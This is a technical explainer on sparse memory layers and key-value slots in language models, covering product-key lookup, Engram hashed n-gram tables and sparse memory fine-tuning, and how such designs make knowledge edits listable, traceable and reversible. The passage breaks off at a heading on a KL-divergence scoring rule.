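# Sparse memory layers and key-value slots for local knowledge updates in language models

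## Memory slots, and what it means to list, trace and undo an update

A sparse memory layer is a part of a language model that stores information in a large table of separate entries, called memory slots, and reads only a few of them for each word it processes. Most language models instead spread what they have learned across billions of numbers, most of which contribute to every answer, so a small correction after release can disturb unrelated answers. If the knowledge to be changed sits in a few known slots, an operator can rewrite those slots, record the change and undo it later.

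### One wrong fact in a deployed model

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights usually stay fixed after release, even as facts change. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, give the example of a model that completes "The chancellor of Germany is" with Olaf Scholz when the right answer has become Friedrich Merz. Retraining from scratch takes too much time and money to be worthwhile for one such error. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, put the training of LLaMA, an early Meta model, at 21 days on 2,048 processors and more than $2.4 million. The operator instead wants an edit, a deliberate change to one fact or behaviour of a trained model.

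Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and each layer adds its output to this state. Attention, the first half of a layer, brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward layer, the second half, then processes each token's hidden state separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function f, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

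Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that this arithmetic already resembles a lookup. They wrote it as FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V. Each row of K is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of V is what the layer adds when the key responds. These layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. In the 16-layer model they studied, each feed-forward layer had 4,096 such pairs, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of them. In at least about 68% of their examples, the layer's top-ranked next word was not the top-ranked word of any single pair, so the prediction came from a combination of pairs and there was no single row to correct.

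### Why training on a few facts damages the rest

The obvious way to correct what the model says about the chancellor is fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. For each example, the training program computes the model's error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, which is called a gradient step. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* that every weight in a feed-forward layer contributes to every token, so changing any one weight can alter the model's behaviour on all future inputs. The result is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities through training on new material, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in small neural networks in 1989.

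Large language models can still lose old knowledge when they learn new facts. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a benchmark of general questions outside the training set. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full ones. Learning fewer facts can also do harm. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a model from the Qwen3 family twenty invented facts one after another. The final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen when each fact had been taught as the same statement repeated, and 46% when each had been taught with 24 varied examples. How much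 an update erases depends a good deal on its own training data. In a further experiment, using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of an old fact by about 38 percentage points, while the way the old fact had been taught made no clear difference.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) calculated how learning a new fact affects old ones in a very small network. A gradient step on a new fact b moves the hidden state of an old fact a by an amount proportional to −(k_b·k_a)δ_b, where k_a and k_b are the vectors that represent the two subjects and δ_b is the error signal on the new fact. The product k_b·k_a measures how similar the two vectors are. It is rarely zero because the vectors share some structure, so each new fact moves the old ones a little. If the new answers are all of a similar kind, the old facts move together in one direction,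 and the model cannot retrieve them even though they are still present. Palit and colleagues also trained a transformer on invented biographies. Its recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered without further practice on them, and then slowly eroded, and only the erosion reflected a real loss of the facts.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) considers three other explanations for the damage: fine-tuning may teach the model to answer whether or not it knows, new facts may displace old ones because capacity is limited, or the network's representations of similar facts may overlap. Its experiments support the overlap explanation, which predicts that the harm falls mostly on entities resembling the new ones.

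### Keys, values, queries and a lookup by hand

A memory slot is one entry in a memory table. It has a key, a vector that decides when the model reads the slot, and a value, a vector that the slot contributes when read. The query is a vector that the model computes from the current hidden state and compares with the keys. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, write the whole operation in three lines, with K for the table of keys, V for the table of values and q for the query:

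I = top-k(Kq)

s = softmax(K_I q)

y = sV_I

The first line takes the dot product of the query with each key, giving one score per slot, and keeps the positions I of the k highest scores. The second applies a softmax to those k scores, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The third adds up the k corresponding values, each multiplied by its weight. The result y goes into the hidden state, in most designs after a further scaling step.

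Take a table of four slots, vectors of two numbers, k = 2 and the query q = (2, 1).

| Slot | Key | Value | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (10, 0) | 4 | 0.73 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (4, 4) | 1 | not read |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0, 10) | 3 | 0.27 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | (5, 5) | −2 | not read |

Slot 1 scores 2×2 + 0×1 = 4 and slot 3 scores 1×2 + 1×1 = 3, so the lookup keeps these two. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e³ about 20.1, the weights are 54.6/74.7 = 0.73 and 20.1/74.7 = 0.27. The output is 0.73×(10, 0) + 0.27×(0, 10), which is (7.3, 2.7).

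Now suppose an update changes the value of slot 3 to (0, 20). The same query then gives (7.3, 5.4). The query (−2, 1) reads slots 4 and 2, so its output stays exactly the same. The query (−1, 3) reads slots 2 and 3, so its output changes from (2.9, 5.6) to (2.9, 8.3), whether or not anyone intended that. The update changed no keys, so each of these queries still reads the same slots.

Real tables are larger. Lin and colleagues used one million slots, with four parallel lookups of 32 slots for each token. Scoring a million keys every time would be slow, so practical layers build their keys from two short lists of half-keys (product keys). Zhao and Jones (2026) estimate in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* that this takes about two thousand scores instead of a million. Memory layers differ from the feed-forward layer partly in degree, since an inactive pair in the model of Geva and colleagues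 also contributes exactly zero. But a memory layer reads around a hundred entries in a million, while that feed-forward layer read hundreds in four thousand.

### Three tests for an update

An update is *enumerable* if somebody can list the entries it changed. In the small example, the list has one line: slot 3, old value (0, 10), new value (0, 20). One can also list the changes from ordinary fine-tuning by subtracting the old weights from the new, but the list would include most of the model's weights, and the next update would change the same ones. Slots shorten the list, but not to one line per fact. For each fact, Lin and colleagues counted the slots that the model read for the question and all its paraphrases, and typically found between 100 and 500. A question about the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban had 477, though training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer it.

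An update is *attributable* if someone can trace an output back to it. A memory layer helps because it produces, for every token, the positions of the slots it read, and an operator can compare those with the slots each update changed. This comparison finds updates that may have caused the output. For example, the query (2, 1) read the edited slot 3, but 73% of the weight went to slot 1. To show that an update caused an answer, one has to remove the update and see whether the answer changes. Ordinary weights provide no list of slots read, so Youssef and colleagues had to train a model to recover an edit's new answer from the altered matrix alone. Its accuracy was above 88% across four models, on edits that each changed one fact.

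An update is *reversible* if somebody can undo it while every other update stays in force. For edits in ordinary weights, *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim as restoring the model's pre-edit behaviour on chosen facts while preserving its behaviour on all other edited facts. The paper assumes that the original model and the editing history are unavailable. In its tests on GPT2-XL, an older model, the method reversed some of the edits made with ROME, which rewrites one matrix. The answers to the remaining edited facts still matched the edited model 74% of the time, compared with 85% for a re-editing baseline and 21% after removing the whole part of the matrix where edits concentrate. Reversal is easier when each edit has its own key. In the examples of *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based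 LoRA* (2026), deleting one edit's key restored the model's original answer, and edits whose keys stayed in place kept working. Undoing one update alone is harder when several have written to the same slot.

### Three strengths of reversal

"Undone" can mean several things, and people who use the word often have different ones in mind.

In the weakest sense, undoing an update means restoring the stored numbers to their old values, such as putting (0, 10) back into slot 3. This is easy to check if someone kept the old values.

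A stronger sense of undoing an update is that the model behaves as if the update had never happened. Restoring the old numbers does not guarantee this, because later updates may have built on the withdrawn one. In some of O'Neill and colleagues' runs, the model learned each new fact from a teacher, which was the same model as it stood after all the earlier facts. Any effect of fact 3 on the teacher's answers could therefore carry into the training for fact 4, and would remain after the numbers written for fact 3 were removed. Research on machine unlearning, which studies how to remove training data from a finished model, has a formal version of this standard. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) calls a removal exact if the resulting model has the same probability distribution as one retrained from scratch without the data. The definition uses distributions because training involves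 chance, so two runs on identical data give different weights. Approximate unlearning, as *MUBox* (2025) describes it, requires only that the two distributions be nearly indistinguishable. Comparing weights does not establish whether the data's influence is gone, since, as *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out, different training sets can produce the same model.

Attempts to reverse edits without records only partly meet this standard. Youssef and colleagues removed the strongest components of an edited matrix and compared the model's next word with the unedited model's. The two matched in at most 94% of cases for GPT2-XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. The edited answer disappeared more often than the original answer returned.

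In the strongest sense, undoing an update means that nothing derived from the data remains, in the model or outside it. This covers paraphrases generated for training, saved copies of slots that a later update overwrote, and traces that no longer show in answers. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which a model failed every question about a fact it had once learned. In the median case, a plain statement of the fact kept 69% of the probability it had gained through learning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates removal, which takes away the data's influence on the weights, from suppression, which only keeps certain outputs from appearing, and warns against treating one as the other. The three senses can also conflict, because the third may require the operator to delete the saved old value that makes the first possible.

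### Reliability, generalization and locality

Researchers who edit models usually report three scores. *Reliability* is the share of edited questions that the model now answers as intended. *Generalization*, or generality, is the same share for rewordings of those questions, such as "Who heads the German government?" *Locality* is the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model gives the same answer as the unedited one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, write them as averages over T edits. Let f_0 be the original model and f_T the model after all T edits, and let the t-th edit have question x_t, rewording x′_t, intended answer y_t and unrelated question u_t:

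reliability = share of t for which f_T(x_t) = y_t

generalization = share of t for which f_T(x′_t) = y_t

locality = share of t for which f_T(u_t) = f_0(u_t)

Because the test uses the final model, an early edit counts only if it still works after all the later ones. Locality measures whether the model's answers match those it gave before editing, so a wrong answer that stays wrong counts as a success.

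Wang and colleagues call reliability, generalization and locality an "impossible triangle" for earlier methods over long sequences of edits. Their fine-tuning baseline on LLaMA-2-7B had a locality of 0.96 after one edit and 0.03 after 1,000, despite a penalty against drift. Newer methods do far better but still trade one score for another. *KLOD* (2026) scored 99.92 out of 100 for reliability, 87.92 for generalization and 78.50 for locality after 3,000 sequential edits to a Qwen2.5 model, and its gains in locality came with some loss of generalization.

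Locality scores cover only a sample of questions, so a score of 1.00 means that none of the tested answers changed, but others might have. A list of changed slots can guarantee, without testing, that some texts are unaffected. If none of a text's tokens read a changed slot, and nothing else in the model has changed, the output for that text stays the same. If any token does read a changed slot, only testing can show how much the change affects the output.

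### Four kinds of store

A *trained memory layer* replaces a feed-forward layer, and its keys and values are ordinary weights learned during training. A *codebook* is a list of edits stored alongside a frozen model, each with a key, a value and a deferral radius, the distance from the key within which the edit applies. A *side memory* is a second copy of one layer's weights that holds the edits while the original stays frozen, with a rule that picks one of the two for each input. A *datastore* is a collection of texts, or of entries derived from texts, that is kept outside the model's weights and that the model searches when it answers.

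## Building a memory layer into a language model

A memory layer helps only if the model can search its table quickly. An earlier design by Jack Rae and colleagues used an approximate search index, which they had to rebuild regularly as the keys changed during training. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) introduced a search method that is exact and takes little compute, and most later memory layers have used it or a variant.

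### Product keys

A product key joins two shorter vectors, called half-keys. The layer keeps one list of first halves and one list of second halves, and each pairing of a half from each list is the key of one slot. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys therefore address 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 slots. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) describes the arrangement as a grid, in which the first half-key gives the value's row and the second gives its column.

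The lookup for one token has five steps:

1. A small network turns the token's hidden state into a query, and the layer cuts the query in half.
2. The layer takes the dot product of the query's first half with each of the 1,024 half-keys in the first list, and of its second half with each of the 1,024 in the second list. That makes 2,048 comparisons.
3. It keeps the k best half-keys from each list.
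4. It pairs these in all k × k ways, adds the two scores of each pair, and keeps the k best pairs. Each pair is one slot.
5. It applies a softmax to the k scores and adds up the weighted values, as in any memory layer.

Adding the two scores in step 4 gives the same number as comparing the whole query with the whole key, because a dot product is a sum over positions. Take two lists of three half-keys, which address nine slots, and let k = 2. Suppose that the query's first half scores 5, 3 and 1 against the first list, and its second half scores 4, 1 and 0 against the second. The full grid of slot scores would be:

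| | Second half: 4 | Second half: 1 | Second half: 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half: 5 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| First half: 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| First half: 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The layer computes only the four sums where the first two rows of this grid meet the first two columns, then reads the slots that score 9 and 7. This shortcut cannot miss a slot that belongs in the top k. If a slot's first half-key is not among the k best, then k other slots have the same second half-key and a better first one, so they all outrank it.

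Lample and colleagues used queries of 512 numbers. A million separate keys of that length would contain about 537 million numbers, while product keys, built from two lists of 1,024 half-keys, contain about half a million. They estimated that this reduces computation about a thousandfold. In their speed test, a model with ordinary keys slowed from 35,000 words a second to 1,200 as the table grew from 16,000 slots to a million, while a model with product keys stayed near 36,000.

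Each half-key is part of the keys of 1,024 slots, so changing one changes when the model reads each of those slots. A value belongs to only one slot, so an update that should stay local has to change values and not keys.

### The 2019 experiment

Lample and colleagues trained transformers on 28 billion words from about 40 million English news articles. In some of the models, they replaced one to three feed-forward layers with memory layers of 262,144 slots. For each token, a memory layer made four parallel lookups, called heads, and each head read 32 slots. The heads shared values but had separate query networks and half-keys.

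Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so a lower score is better. A 12-layer model with one memory layer reached a perplexity of 15.6, against 16.0 for a 24-layer model without one, and ran almost twice as fast. With three memory layers, the 12-layer model reached 14.5.

The experiments also showed that a large table can go mostly unused. In a smaller, six-layer model with a million slots, the test text used only 25.8% of them. Lample and colleagues then added batch normalization, which rescales the queries so that they spread more evenly over the keys. Slot use rose to 80.3%, and perplexity fell from 19.8 to 18.0. Slot use also matters for later updates, because training on a text changes only the slots its queries select, and a new fact cannot be stored in slots that its queries never reach.

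### Memory layers at larger scale

Berges and colleagues at Meta revisited the design in December 2024 and published the work at ICML 2025. They put memory layers into models with between 134 million and 8 billion weights and trained most of them on a trillion tokens. Their largest table had 64 million slots, whose values contained 128 billion numbers.

Their improved version, Memory+, replaces three feed-forward layers spaced evenly around the centre of the model, usually eight layers apart, and all three read from one shared table. It also adds a gate after the lookup:

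output = (y ⊙ silu(xᵀW₁))ᵀW₂

Here y is the weighted sum of the values, x is the layer's input, W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The function silu(z) is z times a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z. Because of the gate, the same slot can contribute strongly in one sentence and weakly in another, so a list of the slots read for a text does not show how much each one contributed.

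The main comparison held the amount of arithmetic per token nearly constant. One of the models compared was a mixture-of-experts model, which holds many feed-forward networks (experts) and uses only a few for each token. The table gives results for the base model of 1.3 billion weights on NaturalQuestions and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For scale, it also includes Llama 2 7B, an ordinary model trained on twice as much text with ten times the arithmetic.

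| Model | Total weights | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| Memory+, 1 million slots | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| Memory+, 64 million slots | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

A memory layer improves factual recall by adding a large amount of storage rather than more arithmetic. The largest Memory+ model has about twenty times as many weights as Llama 2 7B and still scores slightly lower. The gains also shrink as the base model grows. With an 8-billion-weight base model and 16 million slots, the NaturalQuestions score rose only from 25.2 to 27.1, and the score on one of the two coding tests fell by two points.

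Current graphics processors are also poorly suited to sparse reads. They are built to multiply large blocks of numbers, whereas a memory layer mostly fetches scattered rows, so its speed depends on how fast the chip can move data out of its memory. Berges and colleagues used a chip that can move 3.35 terabytes a second, but the standard software reached less than 0.4, and they had to write their own routines to reach 3. Training is harder still, because several tokens in a batch may need to change the same slot at once. Berges and colleagues judged that memory layers still needed substantial engineering before large-scale production use.

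### Choices for the builder

**Table size and slots read.** In Lample and colleagues' six-layer model, a memory with a million slots gave a perplexity of 18.0, while one with 16,000 slots did no better than no memory at all (about 23). Table size hardly affected speed, which depended on the number of slots read per token. That number is set by the number of heads and by k, the number of slots each head reads. With 64 slots read in total, perplexity was about 20.5 whether one head read all 64, two read 32 each, four read 16 each or eight read 8 each. Lample and colleagues settled on four heads reading 32 slots each, which Lin and colleagues later used for sparse memory fine-tuning. Reading more slots improves prediction a little but gives an operator more slots to check when tracing an answer.

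Both groups found that a memory layer works best away from the ends of the model. In the six-layer test, perplexity was worst at layer 1 (21.5) and best at layer 5 (19.8). The model used every slot at layer 1, but very unevenly, with a measured imbalance about three times that at layer 5. A memory layer placed too early is therefore more likely to have slots that many unrelated texts read and many updates may change. Berges and colleagues found that three memory layers spread widely around the centre did better than one, but six did worse than three because each memory layer replaces a feed-forward layer that the model also needs.

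Three memory layers can share one table without extra storage, but an edit to a slot then affects every layer that reads it. Separate tables would confine each edit to one layer, but each table would be smaller for the same total storage.

Berges and colleagues trained their models with the table from the start, which requires a full pretraining run. In *MIDUS*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2025) instead inserted memory blocks into finished Llama models. They set all the new values to zero, so that at first the blocks added nothing and the enlarged model behaved exactly like the original. They then trained only the new blocks, on 1.5 billion tokens.

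Adding memory blocks to the 8-billion-weight Llama raised its average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 66.2% to 69.0%. The best method that inserted copies of ordinary blocks did almost as well, at 68.9%, but it added 3.49 billion weights, while the memory blocks added 0.42 billion. The model with memory blocks also generated text about a fifth faster than the one with copies, though more slowly than the original model.

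Adding a memory layer to an already trained model also limits what an operator can do with its slots. The model's earlier knowledge is still in its old weights, so a new slot can override an old fact, but the operator cannot find that fact in the table and correct it there. In *MIDUS*, each memory block stores 4,096 rows shared by 32 heads, and each head has its own half-keys and its own matrix for converting a row into an output. Kim and colleagues count more than a million addressable slots in their smaller model, but each stored row serves 32 of those addresses, so changing it changes what all 32 return.

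### Addresses computed from the words

In all the layers described so far, training determines which slots the model reads for a given text. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, introduces Engram, a module that instead selects slots directly from the words by looking up short sequences of tokens, known as n-grams.

At each token, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capitalization. It passes each sequence through a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any input into a row number in a table. Since there are far more possible sequences than rows, unrelated sequences sometimes land on the same row. Engram therefore uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table, because two sequences that collide in one table will seldom collide in the others.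 It joins the retrieved rows into one vector e. The hidden state, which carries the context, then sets a gate α between 0 and 1, and the module adds α times a transformed copy of e to the computation after a light smoothing step.

Cheng and colleagues compared two models of 26.7 billion weights that did the same amount of computation per token. One was a pure mixture of experts. The other had 5.7 billion of its weights in Engram tables instead of experts. The Engram model scored 60.4 against 57.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 50.7 against 48.8 on TriviaQA. It gained more, five points, on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Their explanation is that the table spares the early layers from piecing together names and set phrases. In smaller runs, performance was best when the table held 20% to 25% of the weights that stay inactive for any one token, and it fell when the table held much more.

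Switching off Engram's output in a trained model reduced its TriviaQA score to 29% of the previous level, but reduced its reading comprehension scores only to 81–93%. This suggests that much of the model's factual knowledge depends on the table. The model had never run without the table, though, so the abrupt change itself may account for part of the drop.

Computed addresses also ease the hardware problem. The system can compute the row numbers as soon as it has the text, so it can fetch the rows from the computer's cheaper main memory while the chip works through the first layers. Keeping a table of 100 billion numbers there slowed the system by at most 2.8%. A learned address is not available that early, because the layers below must finish before the model can form the query.

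### Knowing in advance where a fact will be stored

With learned addresses, an operator has to run a sentence through the model to find out which slots it reads, and the record is valid only for that wording, that context and that version of the weights. An update at one layer can also change which slots later layers read. In a model with memory layers at layers 4, 12 and 20, a new value read at layer 4 changes the hidden state from which layer 12 forms its query, so layer 12 may read different slots than before. Texts that read no changed slot at any layer are unaffected. For the others, an operator has to repeat the run after the update to see which slots they now read.

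With computed addresses, a short program can list the rows for any phrase without running the model. It can also hash a large collection of phrases to find those that share a row with a given phrase. Training does not change the addresses. The most frequently read rows are also easy to predict because they belong to common phrases, and a small fraction of phrases accounts for most reads.

These addresses belong to phrases, however, and the same fact can be phrased in many ways. Suppose each word is one token. At the last word of "The chancellor of Germany is", Engram reads the rows for "Germany is" and "of Germany is". It reads the same rows at the end of "The capital of Germany is", so a value that pushed the model towards "Friedrich Merz" would do so in both sentences unless the gate suppressed it in the second. The rows for "chancellor of Germany", which the model reads one word earlier,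 would be a safer place for the correction. But the model would not read those rows when asked "Who heads the German government?", so the edit would not affect its answer by that route.

Learned addresses can handle rewording better, because differently worded questions may produce similar queries and so reach some of the same slots. Even when the address is known, the fact may not be stored entirely there, because training adjusts the memory rows and the rest of the model together and may put part of a fact in either.

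### Variants: MoME and fast weights

*MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) combines the two kinds of address. The token selects a row of slots, from 6 to 48 in the main tests, and the hidden state selects among them. A table indexed by a single token gives "python" the same entry whether the text is about snakes or software, whereas MoME can use different slots for the two senses. An operator would know from the word which few slots are possible, but would have to run the model to learn which of them it reads. The gain in prediction was consistent but small. On a base model of 135 million weights, the error measure fell from 0.8633 for a plain token table to 0.8621 for a MoME table of the same size. Letting words with similar meanings share a row helped slightly more, but it means that a change to one word's slots can affect the others in that row.

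An ordinary memory layer stays fixed once training ends, but fast-weight product key memory, by Zhao and Jones of Sakana AI, rewrites its slots while the model is in use. After each chunk of text, one gradient step changes the values read for that chunk so that they reproduce information from it, and another moves the half-keys to spread reads more evenly. This is meant to help the model remember details of a long document. In a test of recalling six-digit numbers hidden in long texts, some models scored below 10% after one reading and above 70% after several readings of the same text.

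Listing every update is much harder here than with a fixed table. Every document the model reads updates the memory, and because the half-keys also change, a recorded slot number may later refer to a different address. Zhao and Jones also found that the model adapted to new kinds of text but had difficulty retaining what it had learned from earlier ones.

### Released models with memory tables

At least one large released model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, has a memory table of this general kind, called Engram. Its tables hold 196 billion numbers, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Engram has two modules, one near the start of the model and one further up. Each looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens with eight hash functions per length, so a token reads 24 rows in each module, from tables of about 16 million rows. The vendor blog memu.pro dates the announcement to September 10,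 2026, and lists the weights of an October version as available on Hugging Face.

Other models use related tables. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) introduces LongCat-Flash-Lite, which keeps 31.4 billion of its 68.5 billion weights in n-gram tables. Google's Gemma 3n uses a simpler table with a row for each token.

In all three models, the words determine the memory address. Sparse memory fine-tuning relies instead on learned slots, which so far appear to be used only in research models, though not only in small ones. *UltraMemV2* (2025) describes learned memory layers with up to 120 billion weights. The computation needed is one obstacle for any large table. *Memory Grafting* (2026) notes that even Engram, whose lookups take little computation, needs a lot of it to scale up when the model must learn the table from scratch. Adding a memory layer to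 an already trained model takes less computation, and Kim and colleagues did this with Llama, as did Goyal and colleagues with a small Qwen model.

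## Teaching new facts by training only selected slots

An operator could teach a fact to a model with a memory layer by fine-tuning only the memory table. Lin and colleagues tried this and still saw substantial forgetting. The model reads some slots for each training sentence, and the gradient step adjusts the values of all of them. Many of these slots have little to do with the sentence's subject. They help with grammar or the general kind of text, and the model uses them for many other sentences. In October 2025 Lin and colleagues therefore proposed sparse memory fine-tuning, which trains only the slots that the model reads unusually often for the new text.

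### Choosing which slots to train

The operator first runs the model over 1,000 random batches of ordinary web text, taken from the DCLM collection, and records for each slot the number of batches in which the model read it. For every batch of new training text, the training program then takes four steps:

1. It runs the model on the batch and counts how often the model reads each slot.
2. It gives each slot a score, which rises with the slot's reads in this batch and falls with the number of background batches in which it appeared.
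3. It keeps the t slots with the highest scores.
4. It takes one gradient step that changes only the values of those t slots.

The other slots that the batch reads still contribute to the output, but the gradient does not reach their values. The keys, the query network and the rest of the model stay fixed.

The score comes from document search, where TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) ranks a word as important to a document if it is frequent there and rare elsewhere. For slot i it is

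score(i) = c(i)/C × ln((B + 1)/(b(i) + 1))

Here c(i) is the number of times the model reads slot i in this batch, C is the total number of reads in the batch, B is the number of background batches, and b(i) is the number of those in which the model reads slot i at least once.

Take a batch with 1,000 reads and two of the slots it touches.

| Slot | Reads in this batch | Background batches with a read | First factor | Second factor | Score |
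|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 990 of 1,000 | 0.040 | ln(1001/991) = 0.010 | 0.0004 |
| B | 10 | 4 of 1,000 | 0.010 | ln(1001/5) = 5.3 | 0.053 |

Slot B scores about 130 times higher than slot A, although the model read slot B only a quarter as often. A slot that appears in every background batch scores zero, no matter how often the model reads it while processing the new text.

Because Lin and colleagues used a single memory layer and trained only its values, their updates never changed which slots the model reads for a given text. Everything that computes the query comes before the memory table and stays fixed. The background counts therefore remain valid after any number of updates, as does an operator's record of which slots the model reads for a sentence. This does not hold for a model with several memory layers.

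### A thousand facts in sequence

Lin and colleagues used a model with 1.3 billion weights and 22 layers. They replaced the feed-forward part of layer 12 with a memory layer of one million slots, each with a value of 1,024 numbers, and pretrained the model in that form.

In the first test, the model had to learn 1,000 TriviaQA facts one after another. Lin and colleagues turned each question into a statement and filled a batch of 64 with paraphrases of it, so that each gradient step taught one fact. They put each paraphrase in its own padded sequence, because a model that sees several paraphrases in a row can copy the answer from the first and learns little from the rest. They set t to 500, so each step changed at most one slot in two thousand.

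The second test used longer texts. The researchers cut 1,824 passages from the Wikipedia articles cited for 100 questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and trained the model on them one at a time. Each batch contained different machine-written rewrites of one passage. They set t to 10,000 because a passage contains more information than a single fact.

After training on the thousand facts, the sparse method had lost 11% of its score on NaturalQuestions, compared with 89% for ordinary fine-tuning and 71% for LoRA, and had learned at least as many of the new facts. On the passages, all three methods scored about the same on the target questions. Ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA did better there than on single facts, probably because the reworked passages were more varied, but both still forgot much more than the sparse method.

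The percentages are relative to low starting scores. The ordinary model scored 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions in several runs whose learning rates were too small to change it, so an 89% loss would leave it close to zero. The model with the memory layer started somewhat higher because it had retained more from pretraining. The comparison shows a large difference between the methods, but on models that could answer few of these questions before the new training.

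### What each part of the method contributes

The memory layer alone does not prevent forgetting. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a model with a memory layer, its loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose to 3.87, compared with about 1.5 for an ordinary model that had not been fine-tuned.

Training only the top t slots taught the model about as much as training every slot it read, and caused less forgetting. Ranking slots by raw read counts, without the background factor, worked as well for learning at t = 500 but caused more forgetting. At t = 50, the raw ranking was clearly worse on both measures, because the choice of slots matters more when only a few can change.

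The background text determines which slots the score protects. When Lin and colleagues used the TriviaQA questions themselves as the background, the model learned slightly less and forgot significantly more, because slots that mattered only for other kinds of text no longer counted as common. Using NaturalQuestions as the background worked about as well as using web text.

Even a well-chosen background protects common uses better than rare ones. The score treats slot B in the example as an excellent place to write, although the slot appeared in four background batches whose texts may depend on it. Lin and colleagues suggest that fully protecting question answering might require weighting every slot that any NaturalQuestions item reads more heavily. In ordinary weights, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* could predict before training which groups of stored facts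 would suffer most from the overlap between their keys and the new ones. An operator with a memory layer could make a similar check in advance by comparing the slots that a new fact would change with the slots read by the facts that must survive.

The optimizer is the rule that turns the error signal into weight changes. Lin and colleagues began with AdamW, the usual choice, which adapts the step size for each weight, carries over some movement from earlier steps (momentum) and shrinks all weights slightly at each step (weight decay). The sparse method already forgot less than the other methods with AdamW. It forgot even less with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient.

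Even when trained with SGD, ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA scored lower on the new facts than the sparse method, which scored above 0.7. Fine-tuning reached at best 0.65 on the new facts, and its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.01. LoRA reached 0.58 on the new facts and 0.09 on NaturalQuestions.

The optimizer also affects whether a list of the selected slots includes every slot that changed. In standard AdamW, momentum keeps moving a value for several steps after its slot was last selected, and weight decay shrinks the values of slots that the program never selected. Blocking the gradient does not stop either effect. Under plain SGD, a slot without a gradient does not move, so only the selected slots change.

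### The core set: how many slots one fact uses

The question that later tests a fact is not available during training, and its wording will differ from the training sentences. If training changes only the values in slots the program selected, it can help with that question only if the model reads at least one of those slots for both the question and the training sentences.

A question typically shares 100 to 500 slots with all its paraphrases. Lin and colleagues call these slots the *core set* of a fact. They then looked for the smallest t that still let the model answer the question.

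| Fact | Slots in the core set | Slots trained to get the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban | 477 | 25 |
| Name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* | 169 | 25 |
| First US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

The size of a fact's core set does not predict how many slots the model needs to train. The fact with the largest core set needed only 25 slots, while a fact with a core set less than half that size needed 100. The main sweep did not test fewer than 25 slots, so fewer might have sufficed for the facts that needed 25.

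A fact is therefore spread over many slots, but an update can change the answer by changing only a fraction of them. This keeps the list of changes short, but it makes the old fact harder to remove, because most of the slots the model reads to answer the question keep their old values. The model gives the new answer because the changed slots outweigh the others.

The program selects slots without access to the question. In the examples that Lin and colleagues examined, its selections mostly matched the core set, and both tended to cluster at the ends of names. Jessy Lin, the first author, calls this "very basic analysis" in a 2025 blog post, *The Continual Learning Problem*. It relied on inspecting coloured sentences rather than on a measurement over many facts.

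Lin and colleagues calculate that the model reads 1,024 slots for each token, but 32 reads in each of 4 heads make 128. They probably confused this number with the length of each value in their table, which is 1,024. The difference matters to anyone planning to record reads, because a 20-token sentence makes 2,560 reads, not 20,480. Their count of 32,768 active numbers per token also covers only one head. Four heads can use up to 131,072, which is still far below the 50 million numbers in the feed-forward layer that the memory replaced.

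### A second scoring rule: KL divergence

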